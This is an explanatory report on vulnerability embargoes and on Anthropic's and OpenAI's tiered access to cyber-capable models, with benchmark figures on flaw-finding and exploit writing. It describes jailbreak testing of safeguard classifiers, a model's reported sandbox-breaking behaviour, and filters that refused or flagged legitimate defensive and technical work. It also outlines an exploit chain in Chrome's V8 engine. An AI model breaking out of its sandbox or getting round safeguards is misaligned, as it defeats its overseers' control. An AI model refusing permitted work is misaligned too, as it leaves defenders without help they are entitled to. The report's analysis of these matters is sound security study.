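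In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Within days, code that could crash unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised that the code contained the data packet he had written for his private report. This suggested that someone with access to the confidential material had leaked it. In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

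A more damaging case began in May 2025, when a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations, at a hacking contest. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, but later found that attackers had been trying to exploit the flaws since at least 7 July. According to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, MAPP members had received details on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The patches were also incomplete, and attackers broke into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese state.

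Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the details. The timing is consistent with a leak but doesn't prove one, since attackers could have found the flaws themselves or learned something from the contest. Microsoft changed the programme anyway, confirming in August 2025 that it had stopped giving demonstration code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those members would instead get a written description when the patch came out.

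Microsoft could identify the source in 2012 partly because the leaked code was distinctive. If a member passes on only the idea of a flaw and an attacker writes new code, investigators have little to trace. Members of a standing programme also receive new secrets every month, so an undetected leaker can keep leaking.

### Embargoes and AI-assisted discovery in 2026

An embargo protects users only while outsiders don't know about the flaw. Independent discovery was a problem before AI. According to jericho.blog, at least six researchers separately found the same Windows flaw in 2009. AI models seem to be making independent discovery more common. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote in April that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same embargoed flaws.

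The Linux kernel's security team had the same experience. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed in early May that any security bug found by AI should count as public. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, drafted a rule that anyone reporting a bug they had found with AI "must treat it as public". His reason was that several researchers consistently reported such bugs at the same time. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that the rule became part of the documentation for Linux 7.1.

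Lang and Tarreau give no figures, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. The two clearest cases of a kernel embargo collapsing in 2026 also had a different immediate cause. On 29 and 30 April Hyunwoo Kim privately reported Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a Linux machine. He also sent patches to the kernel's networking developers, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On 7 May he told linux-distros and asked for five days of secrecy, but the embargo lasted four hours. Another researcher had seen a fix in the kernel's public code, worked out what it was for and published an exploit, so Kim released his own account and exploit. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reports that Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had patches out by the next day, but several other distributors were still working on theirs.

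A week later the same thing happened to a flaw found by the security company Qualys. The kernel developers published their fix on 14 May, and Qualys then told linux-distros and proposed publishing on 20 May. Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026) says somebody soon produced an exploit from the public fix. This embargo ended after about three and a half hours. Qualys posted only a minimal notice and held back its full advisory until 20 May, by which time most distributions had updated their kernels. Qualys judged that this worked reasonably well.

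AI may have helped turn either fix into an exploit, but neither jericho.blog, writing about Dirty Frag, nor Qualys, writing about the flaw it reported, says that it did. Both embargoes were weak from the start, because kernel developers publish fixes before distributors have prepared updates. The evidence that AI is undermining embargoes comes mainly from the duplicate reports and the number of reports that people now have to handle in secret. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, wrote that its processes were "bursting at the seams".

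Other projects have chosen a compromise. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported on or after 1 August. It considered the kernel's rule too extreme and unkind to maintainers, who might feel they had to fix a published flaw immediately. It also thought a shorter deadline would probably have been a good idea for the project even without AI.

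### From sharing a flaw to sharing a model

Under an embargo, a vendor learns of one flaw in a product that it must fix, whereas early access to a model lets an organisation look for flaws in any software it can examine, including its competitors'. A partner in Project Glasswing could find many flaws in programs that it neither makes nor maintains, while a Linux distributor that learned of Dirty Frag four hours early could have misused that one flaw.

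This makes it harder to choose the recipients. In an embargo, the first test is whether a company's product contains the flaw, and even then finders have often overlooked someone. Almost every organisation has software that a model could usefully check, so a developer needs another test. A good one, from the membership rules of linux-distros, is whether an organisation's use of early access will make people outside it safer. A company that fixes widely used code quickly would pass, while one that wants to check only its own systems would have a weaker claim. A developer could also easily copy the list's practice of discussing membership applications in public.

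The "need to know" rule is harder to transfer. Distributors are allowed to use an embargoed report for little except fixing that flaw, but a model has many uses, so a developer has to rely on its safeguards, including its records of what each partner does. The developer can also withdraw access to a model, whereas nobody can make a vendor forget a flaw. But if someone leaks an embargoed flaw, the other vendors may recognise it when it appears in public, as Auriemma recognised his packet. If a partner secretly keeps a flaw it found with a model, nobody else knows there is anything to look for, and only the developer's records might reveal it.

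Early access to a model also doesn't replace embargoes. When a partner finds a flaw in a shared library, somebody still has to tell the maintainers, the downstream vendors and perhaps the peers, and agree with them on a disclosure date. By November Anthropic had reported thousands of findings to maintainers. Many concern only one project and so don't need an embargo among several vendors. But the linux-distros list handled only 139 reports in ten months, and some coordinators were already struggling.

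How long those findings can stay secret depends on who else could discover the same flaws. Anthropic's 90-day deadline allows far more time than the kernel's rule, which is based on the assumption that others will find the same flaw almost immediately. That assumption fits flaws that public models can find, but it is less convincing for a flaw that only a restricted model can find, as long as the restriction holds and no other developer has caught up. A maintainer who receives a report usually can't tell which kind of flaw it describes.

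## How Anthropic and OpenAI have staged access

Anthropic has loosened its restrictions since April 2026, when it gave its strongest model to about 50 organisations. By December, an independent researcher with a paid Claude account could apply for access to a newer, stronger model, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days. OpenAI admitted thousands of defenders much earlier, but when its model reached a more dangerous level in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the riskiest abilities.

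### Anthropic's stages

Most of Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners supply technology that other companies build on. They included Amazon's cloud business, the network company Cisco, the chipmakers Broadcom and Nvidia, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorganChase was the only bank. On 7 April, Anthropic gave these partners and more than 40 other organisations, but not the public, access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls this a "gated research preview". Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

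When Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, it looked for those whose code would hurt the most people if it failed. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, many partners were also using the model to write patches and to check new code before releasing it. Anthropic also listed simulating attacks and rewriting old programs in safer languages as uses. Trusted security teams outside the programme could ask for the search tools Anthropic built for its partners, but not the model itself.

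A week later, on 9 June, Glasswing's partners moved to Mythos 5, while the public got the safeguarded Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards stopped security specialists. Anthropic soon had to suspend both models under a US export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

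On 21 August Anthropic gave companies with an Enterprise plan indirect access to Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that uses the model to scan their code and returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The grants were for fixing live flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects could copy, and making projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few larger pilot grants.

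Direct access to Mythos 5 still went through Glasswing. In September, Anthropic repeated the June pattern. It released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for what its *Made with Fable 5.1* calls "trusted access programs".

Security teams outside Glasswing had until then relied on an older Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but didn't include Mythos. On 6 October, CNA reported, Anthropic combined the two programmes and opened applications for Mythos 5.1 in three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms:

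| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers and bug hunters | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, detecting attacks, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations with staff whose core work is attacking systems to test them | Authorised test break-ins, writing exploits and other attack tools | Up to 75 |
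| Specialized Access | Organisations with authority to test critical systems | Authorised test attacks on power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks, and research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable to its users), physical damage, extortion or interference in elections. By default, Anthropic keeps what users send to Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. It warns approved users that the safeguards may still block work their tier allows.

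According to CNA, Glasswing's existing members move into Specialized Access, which has the fewest restrictions. New applicants don't qualify for that tier just by running critical infrastructure, and Anthropic steers most infrastructure operators towards Defense Access. A water company that joined Glasswing in June may therefore have a less restricted model than a similar company that applies now.

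Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November and is available in all three tiers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Enterprise customers can use it through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. The public version, Fable 5.2, still blocks penetration tests and exploit writing, but in early testing Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1. If the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic maintains, much of what Fable 5.1 blocked was harmless.

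Mythos 5.2 may not be as far ahead of Anthropic's other models as its restrictions suggest. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, it rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%. Anthropic also reports that Mythos scored 76.3% on another test, CyScenarioBench, compared with 67.6% for Opus. But Mediasat points to a footnote where Anthropic calls the two models roughly on par in its other evaluations. An approved team probably gains more from the relaxed safeguards than from the stronger model.

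In early December, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications for Red Team Access within two weeks, but warned that high demand was making reviews take longer.

### OpenAI's stages

OpenAI was planning restricted access months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 10 December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might help attackers use zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create 'High' Cyber Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI planned a trusted access programme. This programme became Trusted Access for Cyber.

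In April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber. It refused fewer security requests than the ordinary GPT-5.4 and could reverse-engineer binaries, working out what a finished program does without its source code. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic's Mythos for cybersecurity* notes that OpenAI presented the release as broader access for verified defenders, rather than a tool for a few major companies.

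By May OpenAI was using small groups too. Developers and security teams could use the general model GPT-5.5 through Trusted Access, but OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure, as a limited preview for specialised work. The preview differed mainly in refusing less. On 22 June OpenAI released the full version, by then under the Daybreak name. It scored 85.6% on the CyberGym test, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the full version to vetted security companies and researchers.

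On 10 August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for specialists in finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue users get general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system that screens requests, though the models' training still makes them refuse some requests. Blue users can look for vulnerabilities, review code, analyse malware, respond to break-ins and check patches. Red users get a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to be better at tasks such as combining several flaws into one exploit.

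OpenAI compared its models and access levels on a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them in its ordinary form and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals had frustrated researchers. Only the newest Red model helped with a request for a Mac program that decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts. The test included only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue access helps with routine defence.

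GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in one test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

By early September, OpenAI's Daybreak had thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. On 3 September it promised to spend $1 billion over about six months on defenders of water, electricity, local government, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source projects. The offer started in the United States, with partner countries to follow within weeks.

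OpenAI was more cautious with its strongest model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, and The Next Web (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. The Stack's *Ad Astra* identifies the first recipients as Daybreak customers. They could use Astra for tasks such as reviewing and patching code. But Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra would refuse to create even a proof-of-concept exploit, the code that shows a flaw is real. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.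 OpenAI said that Blue would get access afterwards, but gave no date. Daybreak customers therefore got the new model before the public, but without the abilities that had led to its Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that OpenAI accepted that the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work.

Blue access still didn't cover exploit writing in November. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Astra with Blue access refused every task in the RemoteExploitBench test, while the new GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for selected Red customers on 5 November, security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were already using it. The model also has the Critical rating, so OpenAI added stricter account security, more monitoring and more frequent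 checks during high-risk work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays security researchers' complaint, first reported by TechCrunch, that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

### Few recipients or many

Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security in June that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". The effect depends on which 200 have access, because a vendor's fixes also protect its customers. Boehm's point is stronger for companies that write their own software, which no vendor will check for them, and for security teams that want to test their own networks. Until October, these defenders had a better chance of getting into OpenAI's programme than into Glasswing.

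The two programmes' sizes are hard to compare. OpenAI's figure of 2,000 includes workspaces as well as organisations, and one company may have several workspaces. Many Daybreak users probably also got less from their model than Glasswing partners did, because OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders, and Blue refuses nearly all advanced exploit requests.

By the autumn each company had adopted part of the other's approach. Anthropic's Defense Access resembles OpenAI's Blue: many people can join, and they use it mostly to analyse and repair. Red Team Access and Daybreak Red both add exploit writing for specialists. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced abilities and later GPT-6 Cyber to small groups first, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. How many people get a model first seems to depend more on how dangerous the company thinks the model is, and how much the company trusts its safeguards,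 than on which company made it.

The two companies still treat people who work alone differently. OpenAI's August terms allow approved individuals into Red, whereas Anthropic accepts only organisations for exploit work. An independent researcher who wants to prove that a flaw is exploitable may therefore have to use OpenAI's model.

Anthropic has also changed how it chooses recipients. When it expanded Glasswing, it considered how many people an attack on an organisation's code would harm. The new tiers depend mainly on the applicant's work, so the maintainer of a small library can now apply for Defense Access just as a bank's security team can. This helps people whom Glasswing left out, but Anthropic is less able to favour defenders whose fixes protect the most users.

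### Access to the model or to its results

A developer can also give people a model's results without letting them use the model directly. In Claude Security, the user chooses a code repository for Mythos to scan but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. The product then lists each suspected flaw with its type, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. The user can open Anthropic's coding tool to make the change, but that tool runs only the models the customer already has, and a person must approve every patch.

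Anthropic argues that direct access is the greatest danger, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. A product that accepts one kind of task and returns one kind of result gives users much less opportunity to do this. Anthropic can therefore offer Mythos scans to Enterprise customers who haven't joined its verification programme.

OpenAI's Codex Security does similar work. It scans code, traces the path an attack could take and writes patches for a person to review, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. But it is a plugin for Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool, so it doesn't limit users to fixed results as Claude Security does.

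Both companies also supply their models to security firms. OpenAI expanded its partner programme on 10 August, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says the models will go into products and services that defenders already use. By early September, partners had announced more than 35 such products and services. OpenAI had proposed in April to reach small hospitals and water utilities this way.

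Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product a partner offers. A security firm's staff may use the model on a customer's behalf if they review the results and hand over only finished work. A firm may also build a defensive product in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. In early December Anthropic wasn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

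These products are less useful to skilled defenders than the model itself would be. A maintainer who doubts that a reported flaw is serious may want to see a working exploit, and if the scanner can't produce one, the customer has to write it. A source-code scanner also does little for a hospital, which mostly runs other companies' programs and rarely has their code. A partner's product that detects break-ins would help a hospital more.

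Limiting the output reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it. Anthropic says Claude Security scans code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code. Unless Anthropic checks for this, a dishonest customer could load a widely used library and receive a list of flaws that also exist on millions of other machines. That customer would still have to write the exploits without Mythos.

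## Why cyber skill is hard to separate from coding skill

Finding flaws in a program takes mostly the same abilities as writing and repairing one, so Anthropic and OpenAI can't easily leave hacking out of a model and keep the rest. If they could, they would have little need for access tiers.

### What a search for flaws involves

A programmer investigating a bug reads unfamiliar code, works out where a value comes from and which functions change it, then guesses at the cause and tests the guess, trying another if it fails. Someone searching for vulnerabilities does the same, but also asks what would happen if an attacker chose the value. OpenAI similarly describes researchers forming and testing hypotheses, tracing how components interact and reproducing unexpected behaviour. Researchers must then determine whether anyone could exploit the flaw in practice, which most programmers rarely need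 to do.

GPT-5.6-Cyber found a flaw of this kind in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8's compiler makes programs faster by skipping checks that seem unnecessary. In one case it wrongly skipped a check while converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value became an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could treat the position as valid and skip the usual check on it. Both spotting and fixing this mistake require an understanding of how the compiler works.

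An attacker needs to do more, starting with proving that the flaw is exploitable, here by using the oversized number to read and overwrite memory that belongs to other objects. V8 keeps that memory in a sandbox, a walled-off area, so the attacker must then chain the exploit with a second flaw to get out, and GPT-5.6-Cyber found one.

Anthropic says Mythos Preview's strength in security results directly from its broader skill at coding and at long autonomous tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train the model on any security tasks. A company may prefer this explanation, since it looks better to produce a dangerous skill by accident than to train for it. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also sees such skills increasingly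 emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming.

GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, had just passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level security tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The near-tie with Mythos Preview is a little misleading, because Epoch AI found that some early comparisons used an internal version of the model that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

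### Coding scores and cyber scores

Claude Opus 5, a general model Anthropic released in July 2026, comes close to testing the link between coding and cyber skill. Anthropic avoided training it or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The results in the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The coding score in the last column is for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

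| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: repairs to real software projects | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits of known V8 flaws | 2 | 99 | 132 |

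In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hint of where the flaws are. Opus 5 found flaws from twice as many starting points as Opus 4.8, and was also better at coding. It roughly matched Mythos 5 at coding and finding flaws, but was well behind at writing exploits.

The results show that leaving cyber tasks out of training didn't keep cyber skill down. They don't prove that coding skill causes cyber skill, because they cover only three models from one company, and newer models tend to improve at everything.

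Older models show a similar split between finding and exploiting. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from its description by producing an input that crashes the program. In the scores R Street cited, Opus 4.6 was about 16 points behind Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which nearly halves the gap. Anthropic dropped the test in July because the best models were scoring close to the maximum. ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit, separates the same two models much more clearly. Cheng and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of 898 known flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 157.

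### Does exploit writing separate more easily?

ExploitBench divides the path from a crash to full control into 16 steps. In the results Cheng and colleagues published in May, every model could trigger the V8 flaws, but no Claude model before Opus 4.6 made progress towards controlling memory inside the sandbox. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox. It gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so even once with the same tooling.

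At that point a developer could have released a strong coding model with little ability to write such exploits. That opportunity had gone by July, when Opus 5 produced 99 full exploits without any deliberate cyber training. In September, OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 newer V8 flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

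As models become more capable, they therefore seem to learn to find flaws first and to write exploits later, without separate training for exploits. Opus 5's weaker results don't show that avoiding cyber training limits cyber skill, because Mythos Preview reportedly had no such training either. Opus 5 may just be a somewhat less capable model; it costs half as much as Fable 5.

A model can also be dangerous without being good at exploits. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on a simulated attack on a company's network, and it completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. In a harder simulation with basic defences such as antivirus software, it got as far as step 22 of 23, one step further than any previous model, though on average it completed fewer steps than the Mythos models. Both networks had outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords,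 so an intruder could get far without inventing a new exploit. Neither had staff defending it, and AISI concluded only that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly protected networks once it was inside, but many small organisations have networks like that.

### Withholding the model or blocking some uses

A developer that wants to keep these skills from attackers must therefore either withhold the whole model or release it and block some of its uses.

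Withholding the model gives outsiders no filter to trick, but it also keeps the model's other abilities from everyone without access. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 changed code throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. This example comes from Anthropic's launch material, so it probably shows the model at its best. Still, programmers with no interest in security had to wait two months after Mythos Preview's announcement for a model of that strength. OpenAI chose a shorter delay, holding up parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards it would use for blocking.

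Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, relying on classifiers to pass Fable 5's flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Axios reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. When the classifiers flag a harmless request by mistake, this handoff inconveniences the user less than a refusal would. Opus 4.8 still poses some risk, since it found flaws in 38.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets with its safeguards off, but it rarely turned them into exploits.

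Attackers will try to get around the classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

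The filters also interfere with ordinary technical work. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard science and engineering tasks, and reported that the classifiers flagged 42% of its requests. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, while Opus 5, whose looser classifiers flagged 5%, scored 44.4%. Some tasks involve computational biology, so Fable 5's biology filter may have caused some of the flags. Still, 42% is far higher than the rate in general use, where Anthropic said the safeguards activated in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions.

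With Opus 5, Anthropic stopped trying to block searches for flaws in source code. Anyone may use the model for this, because checking code for bugs is part of writing secure software. The classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, but Anthropic expected them to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The change follows a distinction Anthropic drew in April. *Section 3*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, lists vulnerability detection as "dual use", with frequent harmless uses, and exploit development as "high risk dual use".

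Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This is true of a bank's internal software, but anyone can read the source code of OpenBSD or FFmpeg, so for open-source projects the rule gives attackers and defenders the same help in finding flaws.

### A model trained to refuse less

Much of the difference between a public model and a restricted one can lie in what each refuses, as OpenAI's specialised variants show. On the company's test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and the safeguarded GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes this as a change in compliance rather than in raw intelligence. OpenAI did also train GPT-5.6-Cyber for exploit work, and it beat Sol on ExploitGym. But Sol did better on the harder ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns.

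Sol's ExploitBench result came from the version for approved Daybreak Blue users, which lacks the external filter. That version completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests, so nearly all the refusals came from Sol's training. The same model could still build browser exploits in a benchmark, so the training had taught it to refuse certain requests without removing the skill.

Anyone who gets past the refusals can therefore use much of that skill. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick a model into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. Astra did not refuse about one request in twelve, though other safeguards might have caught some of those.

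### Reducing cyber skill in training

A model that had never acquired cyber skills would need fewer safeguards, and jailbreaking it would help an attacker less. Anthropic tried to move in this direction with Opus 4.7, released about a week after Mythos Preview. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* quotes the company as saying that it experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them while preserving others.

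The results look mildly encouraging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* describes large gains over Opus 4.6 in programming and other areas. On a test of reasoning about documents, for example, the score rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. Cyber skill barely changed, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card. Opus 4.7 passed 48.6% of AISI's expert tasks, slightly fewer than GPT-5.4.

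So Anthropic was able to improve coding for one generation without a matching rise in cyber skill. These comparisons can't show how much the experiment contributed, or whether Opus 4.7 would have been even better at coding without it. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare two versions of the model, one trained with the reduction and one without.

For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic says only that it avoided cyber training, a weaker measure than reducing the skill. Cyber skill still rose sharply from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

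Actively reducing a model's cyber skill would probably do the least damage if it targeted the later steps of an attack. Programmers seldom need to know how to arrange memory so that a stray write lands somewhere useful to an attacker. But a model that could no longer recognise a missing check would overlook the same mistake in its own code, and defenders would lose a tool for repairing software.

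### How much depends on the tooling

Some security specialists think the software around a model matters more than the model. This tooling selects which files to examine, runs tests, discards false alarms and prompts the model to continue. If they are right, an attacker with a public coding model and good tooling could find many of the vulnerabilities that a restricted model finds.

The best evidence for this view is about finding flaws. Mythos Preview searched curl, which several AI tools had already scanned, and found one minor vulnerability along with four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, quoted by Epoch AI, saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Curl is only one project, and a hard test because it had been checked so heavily, but the 24 flaws its developers announced to the linux-distros mailing list in October suggest that there was more to find.

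Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. These increases seem to be evidence of Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws, but they are hard to interpret because Project Glasswing's credits also paid for a great deal of searching, which might have produced a surge with older models too. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage probably comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

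For exploits, the model matters more than the tooling. With the same tooling and instructions and two hours per task on ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6. Tooling did help on ExploitBench, where one rival model gained full control with two of the 41 flaws, but only when it used its developer's proprietary tooling. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 using the standard tooling. Opus 5's average rose only from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps when Anthropic set the tooling to prompt it to continue each time it stopped early.

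Restricting the strongest model therefore probably does more to keep attackers from getting working exploits than to keep them from finding flaws. An attacker with good tooling and a weaker model may well find a serious flaw, but is less likely to produce a working exploit with it.

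## From a found flaw to a deployed fix

A flaw that a model finds stays on users' machines until people confirm and report it, write and release a fix, and install that fix. In its progress report of 22 May, Anthropic wrote that the speed of finding flaws used to limit software security, but that the limit is now the speed of checking, reporting and patching them. Many of the people who do this work were already short of time before Mythos Preview existed.

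### What happens to a finding

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a finding in its search of open-source code as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces. A reviewer at one of six outside security firms, or occasionally at Anthropic, then tries to reproduce each finding. This takes skill and time, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace of its disclosures.

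The reviewer also rates how serious the flaw is, after Claude has given its own rating. The maintainer may later give another, which Anthropic generally accepts. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical. Maintainers know better which code an attacker can reach, but they may play down flaws in their own work. Inflated ratings waste effort because people use them to decide what to check and fix first.

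Next, somebody has to check whether the flaw is already known. By September, Garrity had counted 18 findings that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck noted another case, in which the security company Aisle had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. This will happen more often the longer findings wait for review.

Claude also finds the same bug more than once. In the autumn Anthropic discovered that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates, and it stopped counting them. Its count of unreviewed reports sent straight to maintainers fell from nearly 5,000 in early October to 3,225 on its dashboard on 2 November. Withdrawn findings explain part of the drop, but Anthropic had evidently sent maintainers many flaws twice.

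Once a finding has passed review, the firm or Anthropic writes a report for the maintainers, with a suggested patch where possible. Anthropic promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many findings. Maintainers were already sorting through many worthless AI-generated reports from other people. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, while others had asked it to send every finding without waiting for review.

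The maintainers then write or correct the patch and test it. In May, Anthropic reported that high-severity and critical flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which would leave out the slow cases.

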